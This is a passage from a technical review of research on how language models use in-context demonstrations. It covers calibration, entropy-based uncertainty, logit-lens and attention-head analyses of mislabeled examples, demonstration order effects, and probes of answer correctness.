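Much of the gain comes simply from using the demonstrations' labels. A temperature fitted to the same predictions lowers the calibration error of Phi-4-mini with random demonstrations from 25.7% to 9.1%. A version of CalibFormer that sees only the model's confidence and whether its last prediction was right does almost as well as the full version (5.47% against 5.41%, averaged over the three open models). Averaging predictions over five orderings of the demonstrations helped much less, leaving an error of 21.4%, and the correction by Jang and colleagues made calibration slightly worse, at 27.8%. A method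 can therefore correct a model's bias toward some answers and still leave its confidence poorly calibrated.

Dhar and colleagues also confirm that adding demonstrations doesn't reliably improve calibration in recent models. Accuracy usually rose with more demonstrations, but Phi-4-mini's uncorrected calibration error fell only slightly on average. On one task, deciding when to call a software tool, calibration got worse while accuracy stayed level.

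All of these corrections assume that the labels in the prompt are right. If every label were swapped, a model that kept to the ordinary meanings would appear to fail on each demonstration, and CalibFormer would lower its confidence in a correct answer. If the model instead adopted the swap, it would appear to succeed, and its confidence in the swapped answer would stay high. Both outcomes are inferences from CalibFormer's design. Dhar and colleagues altered labels while training CalibFormer, to expose it to poorly calibrated cases, but they tested it on the datasets' own labels.

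### Similar, varied and low-entropy examples

Choosing demonstrations that resemble the test input lowered the average calibration error for all four models. For Phi-4-mini, error on a dataset of harmful and harmless requests fell from 46.5% to 24.9%. However, error on the same dataset rose from 16.3% to 18.4% for Qwen3.5-9B, and error on product reviews rose from 14.2% to 18.9% for Gemma. Choosing similar demonstrations is a reasonable default for calibration, but it can increase the error for some models and tasks.

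Some methods choose demonstrations by the model's own uncertainty. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes one that picks whichever demonstration gives the model's output distribution the lowest entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. This requires a separate run of the model for every candidate. Because entropy doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, a mislabeled demonstration that makes the model sure of a wrong answer could score well.

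### Entropy with up to 240 demonstrations

Long prompts show whether confidence keeps growing. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Unveiled*, tested three base models, meaning models without instruction tuning: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Qwen1.5-7B. The easy tasks were news topics, film reviews and commonsense questions. The hard ones were puzzles about the order of three, five or seven objects. For each question, Wang and colleagues drew six random sets of demonstrations, generated ten candidate answers with each set, and combined the probabilities into one distribution over the possible answers. They then computed its entropy:

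H = −Σ p · log p

With base-2 logarithms, this is 0 bits when the model is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely.

The first few demonstrations cut entropy sharply on the easy tasks, and later ones added little. On the puzzles, early demonstrations barely helped, and substantial gains came only with much longer prompts. Qwen1.5 was erratic on the puzzles, sometimes doing as well with 10 demonstrations as with 240.

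Wang and colleagues tested how well low entropy identifies correct answers, though they did not measure ECE. Low entropy often identified correct answers better with more demonstrations, but not for every model and task. For Llama, the AUROC rose from 0.69 with one demonstration to 0.84 with 128 on news topics, and from 0.56 to 0.80 on commonsense questions. For Mistral, it stayed near 0.73 on commonsense questions. For Qwen, it fell from 0.88 with one demonstration to 0.79 with 240 on the three-object puzzles.

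Adding demonstrations also made the models less sure on some questions, which averages don't show. Going from 4 to 128 demonstrations lowered Llama's uncertainty on 90.8% of the news questions and raised it on 8.65%. Increases were much more common on other tasks, affecting 34.5% of the three-object puzzles for Llama with 240 demonstrations and 72.6% of the commonsense questions for Qwen with 128. Some of the added uncertainty was warranted, because Llama's answers also got worse on the puzzles where it became less sure, enough to take 5.9 points off its overall accuracy.

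### Two sources of uncertainty, and a reversed pair of names

Total entropy can be high because each set of demonstrations leaves the model unsure, or because different sets make it confident in different answers. To separate these, Wang and colleagues compute the entropy for each set and take the average. What remains of the total is disagreement between sets:

disagreement = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

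Here are four simple cases with two sets of demonstrations and two possible labels, in bits.

| Probability of "Positive" with each set | Total entropy | Average within sets | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same total entropy, but in the second the answer depends almost entirely on which examples are in the prompt. The last two rows have identical entropies even though the model gives opposite answers, so at least one of them is wrong. Both parts of the entropy can be low if every set of demonstrations has the same misleading labels.

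Wang and colleagues call the average within sets "epistemic" uncertainty and the disagreement between sets "aleatoric". The names come from *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models* (2024), which links aleatoric uncertainty to the demonstrations and epistemic uncertainty to the model's parameters and settings. Most researchers use the terms the other way around. Epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty from a lack of knowledge, which more information can reduce, while aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that more information can't remove. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) follows the common usage and defines epistemic uncertainty as the part due to too few demonstrations. In the standard Bayesian formula, disagreement between possible tasks is epistemic, and the average entropy within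 each task is aleatoric.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, object to the same naming in a related method, which calls uncertainty about an ambiguous question aleatoric even though it proposes to reduce it by asking the user for clarification. They add that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty only has a definite meaning within a particular model of the situation. Even with the names swapped, the disagreement Wang and colleagues measure is not quite the standard epistemic term. It shows how much the choice of examples matters across six prompts, whereas a user with one prompt wants to know how unsure the model is about the task given that prompt.

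The paper concludes that demonstrations help mainly by lowering epistemic uncertainty, which here refers to the model's average uncertainty within a given set of demonstrations. The results for larger models are less uniform. For Qwen2.5-32B on news topics, going from 2 to 128 demonstrations lowered average uncertainty within sets from 0.151 to 0.018 and disagreement between sets from 0.069 to 0.030. On the five-object puzzles, going from 1 to 120 demonstrations lowered disagreement more than average uncertainty within sets, by 0.112 compared with 0.039.

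Wang and colleagues also repeated the same 4 or 10 examples to fill longer prompts for Llama. The average entropy within sets did not fall, though it did when they added different examples, so prompt length alone can't explain the greater confidence. This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found for accuracy and ECE. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues doesn't account for this difference, because it counts repeated and new demonstrations alike.

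### Confidence across the layers

Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the hidden state at the answer position to see where the added confidence arises. On one commonsense question whose correct answer was E, Mistral chose wrongly with 4 demonstrations, and the probabilities of the five options fluctuated across layers. With 32 or more demonstrations, E became the most probable option at about layer 22 of 32 and remained so through the final layer.

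Their general explanation is that demonstrations raise the logit of the correct answer and widen its lead over the alternatives. The averages only partly support this. On the three-object puzzles, the average gap grew for all three models as the number of demonstrations went from 4 to 240. Llama's grew from 0.51 to 0.77. On commonsense questions, Llama's largest logit rose from 24.98 to 28.01 between 4 and 128 demonstrations, but the gap shrank from 2.86 to 2.53.

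Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a higher top logit does not by itself make an option more probable than its rivals. A gap of 2.86 corresponds to odds of about 17 to 1 between two options, and a gap of 2.53 to about 13 to 1. Yet Llama's uncertainty fell on 81.2% of these questions. The average gap must therefore not reflect everything that changed, perhaps because a few questions had very large changes or because probability moved to the answer letters from other words.

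### Self-function vectors

Another approach first takes a measurement inside the model, then estimates uncertainty. It builds on function vectors, which summarize a task using the activity of certain attention heads (the parallel units that carry out attention in each layer). Adding a function vector to a model's hidden state can make the model perform the task without demonstrations. An ordinary function vector averages over many prompts, but Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, build one from a single prompt and call it a self-function vector.

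The method first identifies the relevant attention heads. It shuffles the labels in the demonstrations, which usually harms the model's predictions, and then replaces one head's activity with its average from correctly labeled prompts. It keeps the heads whose replacement does most to restore the right answer, normally twenty. For a new prompt, it adds up the activity of those heads at the last token and injects the sum into the hidden state about a third of the way through the network. The entropy of the resulting answer distribution estimates aleatoric uncertainty. Subtracting it from the entropy without the injection gives the epistemic uncertainty.

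The injected vector is meant to represent the task the model has inferred, so any remaining uncertainty should come from the data. In theory, the estimate should average over many possible tasks, but Chung and colleagues use a single vector. Averages over up to 50 randomly built vectors differed from the single-vector estimate by only about 2% to 3%. This shows that the estimate is stable, but not that it samples from the model's actual distribution over tasks, and they acknowledge that the link to Bayesian inference is indirect. Injecting a single vector can also raise the entropy, which would make the estimated epistemic uncertainty negative, even though the theoretical quantity cannot be negative.

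To test the method, they changed one kind of uncertainty at a time. They raised aleatoric uncertainty by mislabeling between 0% and 100% of the demonstrations, and checked whether the estimate rose too. The table shows the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two always rise together and 0 if they are unrelated. The first task is a set of multiple-choice questions about word categories, such as which of four options is a dog.

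| Model | Word categories, plain entropy | Word categories, self-function vector | News topics, plain entropy | News topics, self-function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.177 | 0.167 | 0.739 | 0.746 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.385 | 0.424 | 0.730 | 0.741 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.734 | 0.798 | 0.767 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.737 | 0.751 | 0.705 | 0.714 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.546 | 0.657 | 0.659 | 0.645 |

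The improvement over the plain entropy of the output is usually small and sometimes negative. The plain entropies show that models generally become less sure as more labels are wrong. This fits a Bayesian learner that allows for labels unrelated to the inputs better than one that considers only the ordinary task and its exact reverse. But with four or more possible labels, even labels that are all wrong need not follow a rule the model could learn, so the result doesn't apply to a consistent swap of two labels, which could leave the model confident.

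For the opposite test, Chung and colleagues rephrased the questions and inserted stray characters. This should raise epistemic uncertainty without changing the aleatoric estimate, so a correlation near zero is best. For LLaMA2-70B, the self-function vector scored 0.026 and plain entropy scored 0.081. For Qwen2.5-7B, the self-function vector scored 0.289, almost the same as plain entropy and much worse than the 0.110 of the 2024 decomposition method whose names Wang and colleagues adopted. Results for detecting wrong answers again depended on the dataset. On mathematics problems with LLaMA2-7B, the self-function vector's AUROC was 0.749 and plain entropy's was 0.554, but on news topics the two were nearly equal (0.845 and 0.843).

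The method uses hidden activity, but its final number is still the entropy of an output. In a side experiment, Chung and colleagues measured a more direct internal signal, which was how closely the direction of each prompt's self-function vector matched that of the task's average vector. On news topics and emotion classification, prompts that led to wrong answers tended to match less well, while on the multiple-choice tasks the match was more uniform. The comparison pooled prompts with zero to ten demonstrations. Prompts with few demonstrations probably produce both more errors and weaker task vectors, so the match may partly reflect the number of demonstrations rather than whether the answer was right.

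## Layer-by-layer studies of mislabeled examples and their position

Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer of GPT-J, an older language model with 28 layers, using demonstrations with either right or wrong labels. The decoded answers were about equally accurate under both kinds of prompt until layer 13 or 14. After that, accuracy kept rising with right labels and fell with wrong ones. The researchers call the layer where the accuracies diverge the critical layer.

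The experiment covered fourteen text-classification datasets, including film reviews, hate speech, news topics and pairs of sentences that may or may not mean the same thing. It tested eleven models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, three of them tuned to follow instructions, on 1,000 prompts per dataset. Each prompt had up to 40 demonstrations, whose labels were all correct, consistently swapped, random, or half correct and half swapped.

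With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's final answers were 28 percentage points less accurate with swapped labels than with correct ones. The loss was 15 points with random labels and 12 points when half the labels were correct. The model also began to follow the swap. On the nine datasets with more than two classes, it chose the label that the swap prescribed about twice as often after 40 demonstrations as after none.

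The losses under random and half-correct labels don't distinguish between versions of the theory. They are measured against performance with correct labels, which help. Even the Bayesian learner with only two concepts, which should mostly ignore noisy prompts, would therefore do worse with them than with a clean prompt it could learn from.

All of these results measure accuracy rather than confidence. For a task with two labels, Halawi and colleagues counted an answer as "Positive" when that word's probability exceeded its median over the dataset. This removes a model's general bias toward one label, much as Zhao and colleagues' correction does, but it also discards the absolute probabilities that a study of confidence would need. Suppose swapped labels lowered the probability of "Positive" from 0.9 to 0.6 for every favorable review and from 0.4 to 0.1 for every unfavorable one. The measured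 accuracy would not change. The claim that confidence also diverges at the critical layer is therefore an inference.

### Stopping the model early

If wrong labels reduce accuracy in the late layers, a model should be more accurate without those layers. Halawi and colleagues call this effect overthinking. The table gives the average accuracy over the fourteen datasets, in percent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

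| Model | Swapped labels, full model | Swapped, late layers removed | Swapped, only late attention removed | Right labels, full model | Right, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Halawi and colleagues found some overthinking in all eleven models, but the size of the effect varied a lot. GPT-J, the most striking of the three cases here, gained ten points from stopping after layer 16. GPT-NeoX, which is more than three times as large, gained less than one point, which is within the margin of error. Stopping Llama-2-7B after layer 19 helped on every dataset.

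Even in GPT-J, stopping early recovers only part of the lost accuracy. With the late layers removed, accuracy is 47.7% under swapped labels and 64.0% under correct labels, so the gap shrinks from 28 points to 16. More than half of the gap is already present at layer 16. This is consistent with how Halawi and colleagues define the critical layer, as the layer where the gap first reaches half its final size. The wrong labels also affect the layers before it, but less.

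Two further results make the effect look less specific to wrong labels. Stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets even when every label was right, so late layers can hurt classification for reasons unrelated to false demonstrations. The effect also depends on wording. Halawi and colleagues tried fifteen prompt formats for film reviews with wrong labels. Accuracy rose through the layers and then fell in ten formats but not in four, and GPT-J did badly on the remaining format whatever the labels.

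### False induction heads

In GPT-J, removing only the attention heads from the late layers helped as much as removing those layers entirely. Removing only the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, left accuracy at 38.0%. These results make sense because the last token can get information about the demonstrations only through attention.

Earlier research had identified induction heads, which find a previous occurrence of the current text and copy whatever came after it. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that do something similar with classes of input. Such a head attends to the labels in the demonstrations, prefers labels that follow inputs of the same class as the new one, and makes those labels more probable. They score the first two properties together:

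score = Σ (attention to labels after same-class inputs) − 1/(K − 1) · Σ (attention to labels after other inputs)

K is the number of possible labels. In the swapped film-review prompt, suppose a head at the end of "The cast is superb" puts 0.3 of its attention on each label after a favorable review and 0.1 on each label after an unfavorable one. Its score is (2 × 0.3) − (2 × 0.1) = 0.4. Both favorable reviews in the demonstrations are labeled "Negative", so copying their labels pushes the answer toward "Negative".

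Halawi and colleagues used only a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals to pick the five GPT-J heads with the highest scores, about 1% of the total. They set these heads' outputs to zero and tested the model on the fourteen real datasets. On average, this narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels by 38.9%, and accuracy with correct labels fell by only 1.3 points. The gap narrowed by 31.5% for random labels and 15.1% for half-correct ones. Zeroing five heads chosen at random barely helped, and it widened the average gap for random and half-correct labels.

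They also decoded the five heads' outputs with the logit lens. The swapped label's logit rose by 6.5 more than the correct label's, compared with an average difference of −0.04 for random sets of five heads. The 6.5 can't be converted into odds for the final answer, because the lens rescales each head's output as if it were the model's whole hidden state.

Halawi and colleagues call these false induction heads, but their definition doesn't require the demonstrations to be false, and the same copying would promote the right label if the demonstrations were right. Removing the heads probably lowers accuracy only slightly in that case, because the model can classify most reviews without help. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which studies demonstrations where every sum is one too high, identifies two more groups of heads involved in handling false demonstrations. It also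 warns that zeroing such heads may damage useful abilities, since they help the model solve a cipher and add in base 8.

### Separating the demonstrations from the meaning of the labels

When labels have no meaning of their own, a model has to rely on copying them from the demonstrations. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn labels such as "foo" and "bar" from up to twelve demonstrations. Heads in the middle layers write the class of each example into the hidden state of its label token. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers then find the labels whose class matches the new input and copy them, much as the heads in GPT-J do.

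Gao and Gao measure the result as a margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other one. The margin is in nats (natural-log units), and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For twelve demonstrations with invented labels, the average margin in Qwen3-4B was 0.68 nats. Removing twenty readers lowered it by 0.74 nats, enough to eliminate it, while removing twenty random heads had almost no effect.

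They then used the ordinary words for the classes as labels, either correctly or swapped. "Right" here means the label that the demonstrations prescribe, so a positive margin under swapped labels means that the model follows the swap. If R is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and P the part that follows the words' ordinary meaning, then

margin with right labels = R + P, and margin with swapped labels = R − P

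Half the sum of the two margins gives R, and half their difference gives P. The results for four sizes of Qwen3, in nats, are:

| Parameters | Right labels | Swapped labels | R (demonstrations) | P (word meaning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

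Unlike the accuracies from GPT-J, these margins reflect output confidence. For the model with 4 billion parameters, a margin of 5.40 corresponds to a probability of 99.5% for the right label, counting only the two labels, and a margin of 0.35 corresponds to 59%. Twelve swapped demonstrations thus leave this model close to undecided on average, although individual prompts could still lean strongly toward either label.

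The ordinary meaning of the words still influences the final answer here, about as much as the demonstrations do. Some late heads reduce that influence. In the 4-billion-parameter model, Gao and Gao found 54 upper-layer heads whose removal strengthened P, by 3.6 nats in total when they added up the separate effects. So the ordinary answer may weaken in the late layers because some heads copy the swapped label, because others suppress the ordinary one, or both. These experiments don't show whether GPT-J has such suppressing heads.

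### One wrong example among several

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) uses tasks where only the demonstrations determine the right answer, unlike judging film reviews, which the model learned in training. In one task, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to work out which from examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and "9 ? 4 = 13" before answering "6 ? 3 = ?". In the other, invented words stand for colors and objects. Without demonstrations, the four models tested (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) got 32% to 42% of the arithmetic right and at most 8% of the invented words. With four correct demonstrations, every model exceeded 80% on both tasks.

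Jiao and colleagues then made one of the eight demonstrations wrong, for instance by giving 15 as the answer to "3 ? 5" among examples of addition. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points across models, tasks and positions, and by as much as 58 points on arithmetic.

One mislabeled example would barely change the conclusion of a Bayesian learner that looked for one rule and allowed for occasional errors. Suppose one example in ten is wrong, with the two other operations equally likely to replace the true one. Each example of addition favors addition over multiplication by 0.9/0.05, or 18 to 1. Three examples of addition and one of multiplication favor addition by 18², or 324 to 1.

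The size of the loss is closer to what would result if a model picked one demonstration at random and applied its rule. Such a model would lose 25 points with four demonstrations, 17 with six and 12.5 with eight, or 18 on average. This compares only averages, and the differences between positions show that the models do not pick evenly. Still, the errors suggest that the models copy the wrong example's operation. When a wrong example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer followed that example's operation 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random between the two wrong operations.

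To see where the conflict arises, Jiao and colleagues trained a linear probe for each operation at every layer to detect whether that operation appeared in at least one of the four demonstrations. When three demonstrations used addition and one used multiplication, both probes responded. The signals emerged in the early and middle layers, roughly layers 5 to 20, and then stabilized.

Jiao and colleagues interpret the probes' outputs as the model's encoded confidence in each rule, which goes further than the training task supports. The probes were trained to detect whether an operation was present, and both operations were in the prompt, so the probes should detect both. They could give the same outputs for a model that was confident in addition and treated the odd example as a mistake. The results show that the hidden states contain information about the wrong rule, but not how confident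 the model is in it. These are also not correctness probes.

The logit lens shows a preference between the two rules only near the model's final layers. Jiao and colleagues changed the question to ask the model to name the operation. In the results they highlight, both names had almost no probability in the early layers or in the first five of the fifteen later layers shown, then became more probable. At the last layer shown, the right operation had a probability of 0.53 when all the demonstrations were right. When one of the four was wrong, the right operation had 0.39 and the wrong one 0.22, a ratio of less than 2 to 1.

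They also found that one wrong demonstration raised Qwen3-4B's average next-token entropy from 0.095 to 0.116 nats as it wrote out its reasoning. The standard deviation was more than 0.02 in both conditions, so the two distributions must overlap considerably. This entropy is averaged over all of the reasoning, so it measures confidence in the final answer only loosely.

### Heads that admit the conflict and heads that give in to it

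Jiao and colleagues infer from the gap between the probe and lens results that the model encodes the conflicting rules in its early and middle layers and selects between them, sometimes incorrectly, in its late layers. They searched for attention heads responsible for each of these two phases.

What they call a vulnerability head attends heavily to one position in the list of demonstrations and changes its output a lot when the example there is wrong. They multiply the head's average attention to the position by its relative change in output:

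sensitivity = ‖output with wrong example − clean output‖ / ‖clean output‖

Susceptible heads are those whose direct contribution to the final logits shifts most from the right rule toward the wrong one when a single example changes. In Qwen3-4B, vulnerability heads are mostly in the early and middle layers, while susceptible heads are mostly in the late layers.

Jiao and colleagues then removed heads of each kind and tested the models on arithmetic with one wrong example. The table shows the relative change in accuracy, in percent, after they removed eight heads.

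| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +4.9 | +8.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.9 | +1.9 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +11.1 | +4.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.6 | +2.0 | −2.6 |

The comparison with random heads supports a causal role for the vulnerability heads, because removing heads usually does harm. But the gains are modest and unstable. Removing five vulnerability heads from Llama-3.2-3B, rather than eight, had no effect, and no choice of heads improved Qwen3-4B by more than 2%. Most of the damage from a wrong example must pass through other parts of the model, or through these heads together with others.

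Susceptible heads seem to be less tied to one task than vulnerability heads. In Qwen3-4B, the arithmetic and invented-word tasks shared ten of their top twenty susceptible heads and four of their top twenty vulnerability heads. Removing ten susceptible heads chosen on the invented-word task improved arithmetic performance by 3.8% on average across the models.

### The order of the demonstrations

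If the demonstrations are independent examples of one fixed task, their order should not affect a Bayesian learner. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders of four correctly labeled film reviews on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Accuracy was above 85% for some orders and about 50%, which is chance, for others.

No order worked well for every model. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. The rankings of the 24 orders for the GPT-3 models with 2.7 and 175 billion parameters had a correlation of only 0.05. With most bad orders, the model gave nearly every input the same label. Zhao and colleagues' correction raised accuracy, but large differences between orders remained.

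Lu and colleagues also found a link between demonstration order and output confidence. They had each model generate new inputs, without reliable labels, and recorded its predictions for them under every order. In the largest GPT-2, orders that made every answer look certain tended to give lower accuracy. Choosing the orders with the highest average entropy, where the model was least sure, raised its accuracy on film reviews from 66.8% to 76.7%, and choosing those with the most balanced predictions raised it to 81.8%.

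Newer models vary less, though order still matters. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each on fifteen models. Changing the order gave an average standard deviation in accuracy of 2.0 percentage points, and changing the examples gave 2.3. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples (2.3 against 2.0). On tasks that need no reasoning, longer prompts tend to reduce the effect of order. But *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that when demonstrations included written-out reasoning, accuracy varied more between orders as the number of demonstrations grew.

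The position of the whole block of demonstrations in the prompt also affects predictions. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved an unchanged block of five demonstrations between the system prompt, which holds general instructions, and the user's message. In a small Qwen model, this changed up to 45.5% of the predictions on news topics. Larger models' predictions generally changed less. On a test of inference between sentences, moving the block from the user's message to the start of the prompt changed under 10% of answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 model and over 20% from a 3-billion-parameter one.

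Answers were least stable when the demonstrations came after the question. A likely reason is that these models process text from left to right, so the hidden states for the question's words cannot contain information from demonstrations that come later. Cobbina and Zhou looked only at outputs and did not test this explanation.

These studies all reordered or moved correctly labeled demonstrations. Jiao and colleagues kept the order fixed and changed which example was mislabeled, and found that the damage depended on its position. Their arithmetic task isolates this effect particularly well because the examples are interchangeable and the model doesn't already know what the question mark means. Removing five to ten vulnerability heads reduced the variance between positions by 12% to 22.5%, so most of the position effect comes from something else.

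Order effects are compatible with Bayesian inference if the rule might change within the prompt, but Gao and Gao's results suggest a more mechanical explanation for at least some of them. Their reader heads' attention logits are 0.5 to 0.85 nats higher for the last label than for the first. About two dozen other heads, which they call brakes, make the model less likely to predict whichever label came last. When they removed the brakes from Qwen3-4B, the model became biased toward the most recent label.

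The two biases cancel on average but not for each prompt. When Gao and Gao shuffled twelve demonstrations, the average margin stayed the same, but the margin changed by more than a nat on half of the prompts. At the average margin of 0.68, the right label has a probability of 66%. Lowering the margin by one nat reduces that probability to 42%, and raising it by one nat increases it to 84%. Chlon and colleagues described the same pattern for sequences of symbols, where models were close to Bayesian on average but unreliable for a single order. A model can therefore agree with Bayes' rule on average even if its mechanism is sensitive to order.

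None of these experiments included a trained correctness probe, so they don't show whether a reordering that changes output confidence also changes the model's internal signal of correctness.

### What the logit lens can miss

Wrong labels may already influence GPT-J in the early layers where the lens results match, because the lens misses information that is not yet in the form the final step reads. In Jiao and colleagues' experiments, probes found the wrong rule in early and middle layers, where the lens gave the rule's name almost no probability. The tasks and models differ, but if the same holds for GPT-J on film reviews, it could contain a good deal of information about the label swap before its critical layer.

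Accuracy can also match at the start of the network simply because the lens decodes little of use there under any prompt. Without the median correction, GPT-J's early layers were no better than guessing on some datasets. The gap between right and wrong labels opens as the model begins to give the label words substantial probability. Before that, the lens compares two very improbable labels.

A change from one layer to the next also doesn't always mean that the model has changed its assessment. In Jiao and colleagues' clean prompts, the lens probability of the right operation over the last five layers was 0.62, 0.52, 0.23, 0.34 and 0.53. These prompts contained no errors, so the model probably didn't lose confidence and then regain it. The later layers may use a format that the final step reads badly until the end.

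Small errors in applying the method can greatly change its results. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the study normalized the final hidden state twice, because common software returns that state already normalized. As a result, the top decoded word matched the model's actual top word in only 16% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. After the correction, it matched in 96% to 100%.

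Halawi and colleagues stress one advantage of the lens over a probe. A probe with thousands of inputs can often extract an easy property whether or not the model uses it, whereas an answer found by the lens lies along a direction that the model later uses. The lens's success is therefore stronger evidence than a probe's that the model uses the answer, though its failure is weaker evidence that the answer is absent. Belrose and colleagues also observed overthinking with their tuned lens, so this central finding is not just an artifact of the plain lens.

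### What removing heads can prove

Removing five heads from GPT-J closed 38.9% of the gap, so these heads contribute to the imitation of wrong labels but don't fully explain it. Gao and Gao's results in Qwen3-4B give a reason to expect this partial effect. No head there directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. No single head they removed lowered the margin by more than 0.14 nats.

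The result also depends on the value that replaces a head's output. If a head's usual output is far from zero, setting it to zero gives later layers an input unlike any in training, which may cause some of the damage. Halawi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using the head's average output instead, but that average has to come from suitable prompts. Gao and Gao kept 67 heads they believed to be responsible for the answer and replaced the outputs of the others with averages from ordinary text. The margin fell from 1.13 to −0.79 nats, but keeping 67 random heads gave nearly the same margin, −0.83. With averages from ordinary text, the test could not distinguish a good set of heads from a bad one, but it could with averages from closely matching prompts.

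Even a clean removal shows only that a component matters, not what it carries. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, illustrates this limit using prompts about arithmetic, dates and times instead of mislabeled demonstrations. In one Qwen model, removing five heads badly damaged answers to questions about adding and subtracting clock times. Restoring only the leading head's activity over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage caused by removing that head. Probes could also read task information from the selected heads. These results suggest that the leading head carries the operation to perform.

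Quirke then moved the head's activity from a prompt about addition into a matching one about subtraction. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21 nats. But activity from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target raised the log-probability of that prompt's answer by 1.34 nats, so the head had carried over something general about the source prompt, not an instruction to add. In about half of the model-task combinations, none of the heads he tested transferred an operation cleanly. Similarly, removing the five heads in GPT-J shows that they are a cause of wrong answers, but not that they represent "the false answer" in a form one could read as a warning.

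### Whether the model knows the right answer

Halawi and colleagues conjectured that a model given wrong demonstrations computes the right answer internally but outputs a wrong one. Results from GPT-J give this some support. Stopping at layer 16 raises its accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7%, so at least one input in ten must have a right answer in the middle of the network and a wrong one at the end. The same reasoning provides almost no support when applied to GPT-NeoX.

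They also tested whether the model simply learns new names for the classes, whether or not the names are wrong. They replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in the film reviews. With wrong demonstrations, accuracy still fell in the late layers, but the middle layers no longer did better than chance, so the ordinary meaning of the labels does matter. The result also suggests that the lens detects a learned association between praise and the word "Positive" in the middle layers of GPT-J, and that it can't recover an early right answer when training provides no such association.

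Ruscio and Thompson avoid the word "know" for this reason. They studied factual questions with three fixed demonstrations, none of them mislabeled, in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested separately whether the right answer's first token was readable in the middle layers and whether the model selected it at the end. To count as readable, the token had to outscore up to eight plausible wrong answers of the same kind, such as other birthplaces. They repeated the readability test with the logit lens, a tuned lens and a trained probe, and checked the probe against one trained on random labels. In a substantial share of the models' errors, the right token was readable but the model still chose another.

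They then strengthened the right answer's direction in the final hidden state to its typical level when the model answers correctly. In most models, the right first token then ranked highest in the majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. If the model had encoded the complete answer and only failed to output it, a correct first token should have led to a correct answer more often.

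When demonstrations are mislabeled, a model can represent "The cast is superb" as praise and also represent "Negative" as the label the prompt requires for praise. The lens would then show "Positive" in the middle layers and "Negative" at the end, as it would for a model that represents its own answer as a mistake. Distinguishing these cases would require measuring whether the model's hidden state marks the answer "Negative" as right or wrong, which the decoded label words do not show.

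## Probes for uncertainty and correctness under helpful and misleading context

A correctness probe could show whether a model represents its own answer as a mistake. Training one requires graded answers, whereas the model already computes a probability for each answer it generates. The probe is therefore worth training only if hidden states contain information about correctness that the probability doesn't. Studies from 2026 disagree about whether they do, mostly because they use different baselines and train probes to predict different things.

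### Evidence for an extra signal

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B to answer 7,227 trivia questions. The model gave its most probable answer and stated its confidence. It then saw its answer again, judged it right or wrong, and answered a second time. The added context was the model's own answer, with no misleading demonstrations or passages. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones.

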